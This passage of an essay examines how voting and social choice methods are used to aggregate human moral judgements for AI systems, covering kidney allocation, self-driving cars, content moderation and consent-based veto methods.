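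Conitzer and colleagues claimed only that combining people's answers cancels out idiosyncratic mistakes, and it does cancel some. For example, it should cancel much of the inconsistency that participants in the kidney study showed on contested pairs. But this brings the result closer to what people usually think, which supports the claim that the rule predicts their judgments, not the claim that it has moral authority.

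The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. In a book chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but it's less clear that any number of years of waiting is the correct equivalent of a decade of life. If no number is correct, Ana's rate of 6 and Ben's rate of 2 aren't mistakes, and averaging them can only be a compromise. If one is correct, we still need some reason to think that people are right more often than not, and we can't get that reason by counting their votes.

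Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds a related conflict between two common reasons for consulting the public: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and crowds make better decisions. Judging whether crowds decide better requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, but people who give the first reason usually want to avoid imposing such a standard.

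### Choices that designers make before the vote

Baum's main objection is that society has no single collective view for a machine to discover. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how designers measure those views, and how they combine them.

Standing, meaning whose views are counted, can decide the outcome by itself. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, nobody else has a say about the pollution it causes. Baum cites a study in which the way a self-driving car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by 13%. Elections usually exclude children, although about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Future generations and animals can't answer a questionnaire, so someone would have to speak for them.

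The method of measuring people's views matters because people don't have one consistent set of them. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that observes her driving will learn to go fast, while a car that asks how people should drive will learn to save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from the researchers' methods.

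Disagreements about how to combine views can also be moral disagreements. Suppose one person thinks excessive pollution should be absolutely forbidden and another thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A program can't add these views up if it records both as infinitely strong, but limiting their strength misrepresents both people, since they reject trade-offs.

All three choices affect whether patient A or patient B wins. A majority vote among Ana, Ben and Cal favours B, but A would win if two more people like Ana had standing. A would also win if the hospital measured the strength of people's preferences and added up their raw margins.

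Designers can't avoid these choices by putting them to a vote, because they must first decide who votes and how. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote through the votes of men. Baum later argued in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) that designers can exploit the same choices by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or dividing people into groups that favour one side.

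Baum and Slavkovik (2025) developed the objection in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. (This is Kevin Baum; Seth Baum wrote the papers from 2020 and 2024.) The paper responds to a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and others, which argued that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback. Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting can't replace weighing moral considerations and "merely relocates it—often opaquely".

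One example is a social media platform that must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it would protect the child's dignity, while keeping it would preserve a historical document and public access to it. If the platform counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If any serious consideration against an option vetoes it, neither option is permissible, because keeping the photograph exposes the child and removing it suppresses a historical document.

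A platform that asks its users to vote still needs a way to weigh benefits against objections. Each user has to do this weighing, and a designer who models the users with weighted sums has already assumed that a large enough benefit can outweigh any objection.

Baum and Slavkovik also question anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who holds which view. The position paper emphasises this property, but a person's role or experience may sometimes justify giving them more influence. Some decisions may not be the group's to make. They argue that if a phone's owner wants it to block nude images, a vote among all users about what is acceptable would violate the owner's autonomy.

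### What designers can reply

Designers can reply that every working system involves choices like these. As Seth Baum acknowledges, if one person builds a fixed ethical theory into a machine, only that person has standing. The objection therefore refutes the claim that voting lets designers stay neutral. Designers can still argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but they have to defend how they provide it.

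They can also reply that people can contest these choices if the designers make them explicit. In the food charity's system, a pantry director can argue that employees have too many votes. It was harder to object when the outcome depended on which pantries a dispatcher remembered. Baum and Slavkovik, who don't reject voting, also want its assumptions to be explicit and open to revision. But openness alone isn't enough, because somebody must also have the power to change the numbers and a reason to listen, and the people who ate the donated food had no votes.

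Noothigattu and colleagues can also reply that they proposed voting only for crashes that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle. The car has to do something in such a crash, so the vote should be compared with whatever the car would do without it. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to use the vote only when those principles don't decide the case.

This reply is less helpful for organ allocation, because a score that ranks every patient on a waiting list is the allocation policy and applies to ordinary cases every day. Even for cars, the law may leave a case unsettled because legislators never considered it, and some reasons for choosing one victim over another could still be unacceptable.

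### Excluding judgements before combining them

Noothigattu and colleagues ask in their paper whether gender and profession should help determine who lives and dies, but their system uses both.

There is a good case for excluding judgements based on social status. If the car protects doctors because many people admire them, a homeless person is more likely to die because many people don't admire the homeless. Combining more of these judgements won't fix this problem, as the example with 101 judges shows.

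The way designers exclude status also matters. If they never mention it in the questionnaire, people can't respond to it directly. If people see it, designers can estimate its weight together with the others and then set that weight to zero. A worse method is to show status to people but leave it out of the model. Suppose people favour wealthy patients, and the wealthy patients in the questionnaire tend to work longer hours. The program will then attribute some of the preference for wealth to working hours, so the prejudice will still affect later decisions through the weight given to working hours.

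Sometimes the problem is a person's reason for counting a feature, as with the interviewees who counted heavy drinking against a patient out of blame rather than medical concern. A designer can't tell from people's choices how much of the weight they give to drinking comes from blame, and removing drinking from the questionnaire would also exclude the medical concern.

Excluding people is more drastic than excluding judgements, because a person whose judgement about status doesn't count can still influence how much waiting time matters. Seth Baum considers leaving out people with dangerous antisocial views, but somebody would have to decide which views qualify, and ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

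Legislators, courts, an ethics board or the designers could decide what to exclude. They could also ask the public whether status should count. People might reject status as a principle even though it sways them in particular cases, much as a group in the discursive dilemma can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. But if most people endorse the prejudice, they will vote to keep it. Anyone who overrules them is making a moral judgement and needs to defend it with reasons other than the vote.

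### Deciding what society can accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, and leave the choice among them for later. In their model of collective consent, each person scores every option, sets a threshold, and consents to the options that reach it. The method then returns the options that have society's consent, which may be all of them or none.

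Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple majority requirement addresses the first but may leave a minority unprotected. To protect minorities, they adapt the proportional veto core, which lets a group block options in proportion to its size. Only people who find an option unacceptable can help to block it.

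Their preferred method, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, combines the two protections. An objecting group can block an option if the group's size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, is greater than the share of all options that at least one member does not prefer to it.

Suppose 100 people consider ten allocation policies. Sixty accept policy X, and 30 of the other 40 all prefer the same six policies to it. The objectors' strength is 30/60 = 0.5. The share of policies they don't all prefer to X, including X itself, is 0.4. Because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, they can block X. Under the proportional version, their strength would be 30/100 = 0.3, which is too low to block X.

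If more people reject an option than accept it, the result of the division is above 1, so they can always block it. Every permitted option therefore has the consent of at least half the people. The method also guarantees that a group can keep out a certain share of the options whatever everyone else reports:

| Size of group | Proportional version | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of options | 11% of options |
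| 30% | 30% of options | 43% of options |
| 45% | 45% of options | 82% of options |

A further step compares the remaining options. If everyone consents to at least one option, it ensures that only unanimously accepted options pass.

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on data that included 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical prompts. People had ranked the answers and could flag any they found unacceptable. In 50 of the sets, majority approval permitted an answer that a minority could block under the proportional standard. In 52, the proportional version permitted an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did neither, as the proofs guarantee.

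Their kidney data are weaker evidence of consent. The researchers used the feature weights of 301 people and assumed that a person consented to a patient receiving a kidney if the patient's score was above zero. But the weights show how a person ranks patients, not which patients the person would find unacceptable. If we measured waiting time from the average instead of from the day a patient joined the list, everyone's ranking would stay the same, but some positive scores would become negative.

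The method can also rule out every option. A developer can withhold all four answers to a prompt, but a hospital with a kidney to transplant still has to give it to someone. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their views truthfully, and leave open how much someone could gain by claiming to find more options unacceptable than they really do.

Even honest consent supports only the claim that the result is a fair compromise. A minority can use its veto to block policies that favour people based on social status, but it can also block policies that treat former criminals like other patients if 30% of the voters find that unacceptable.
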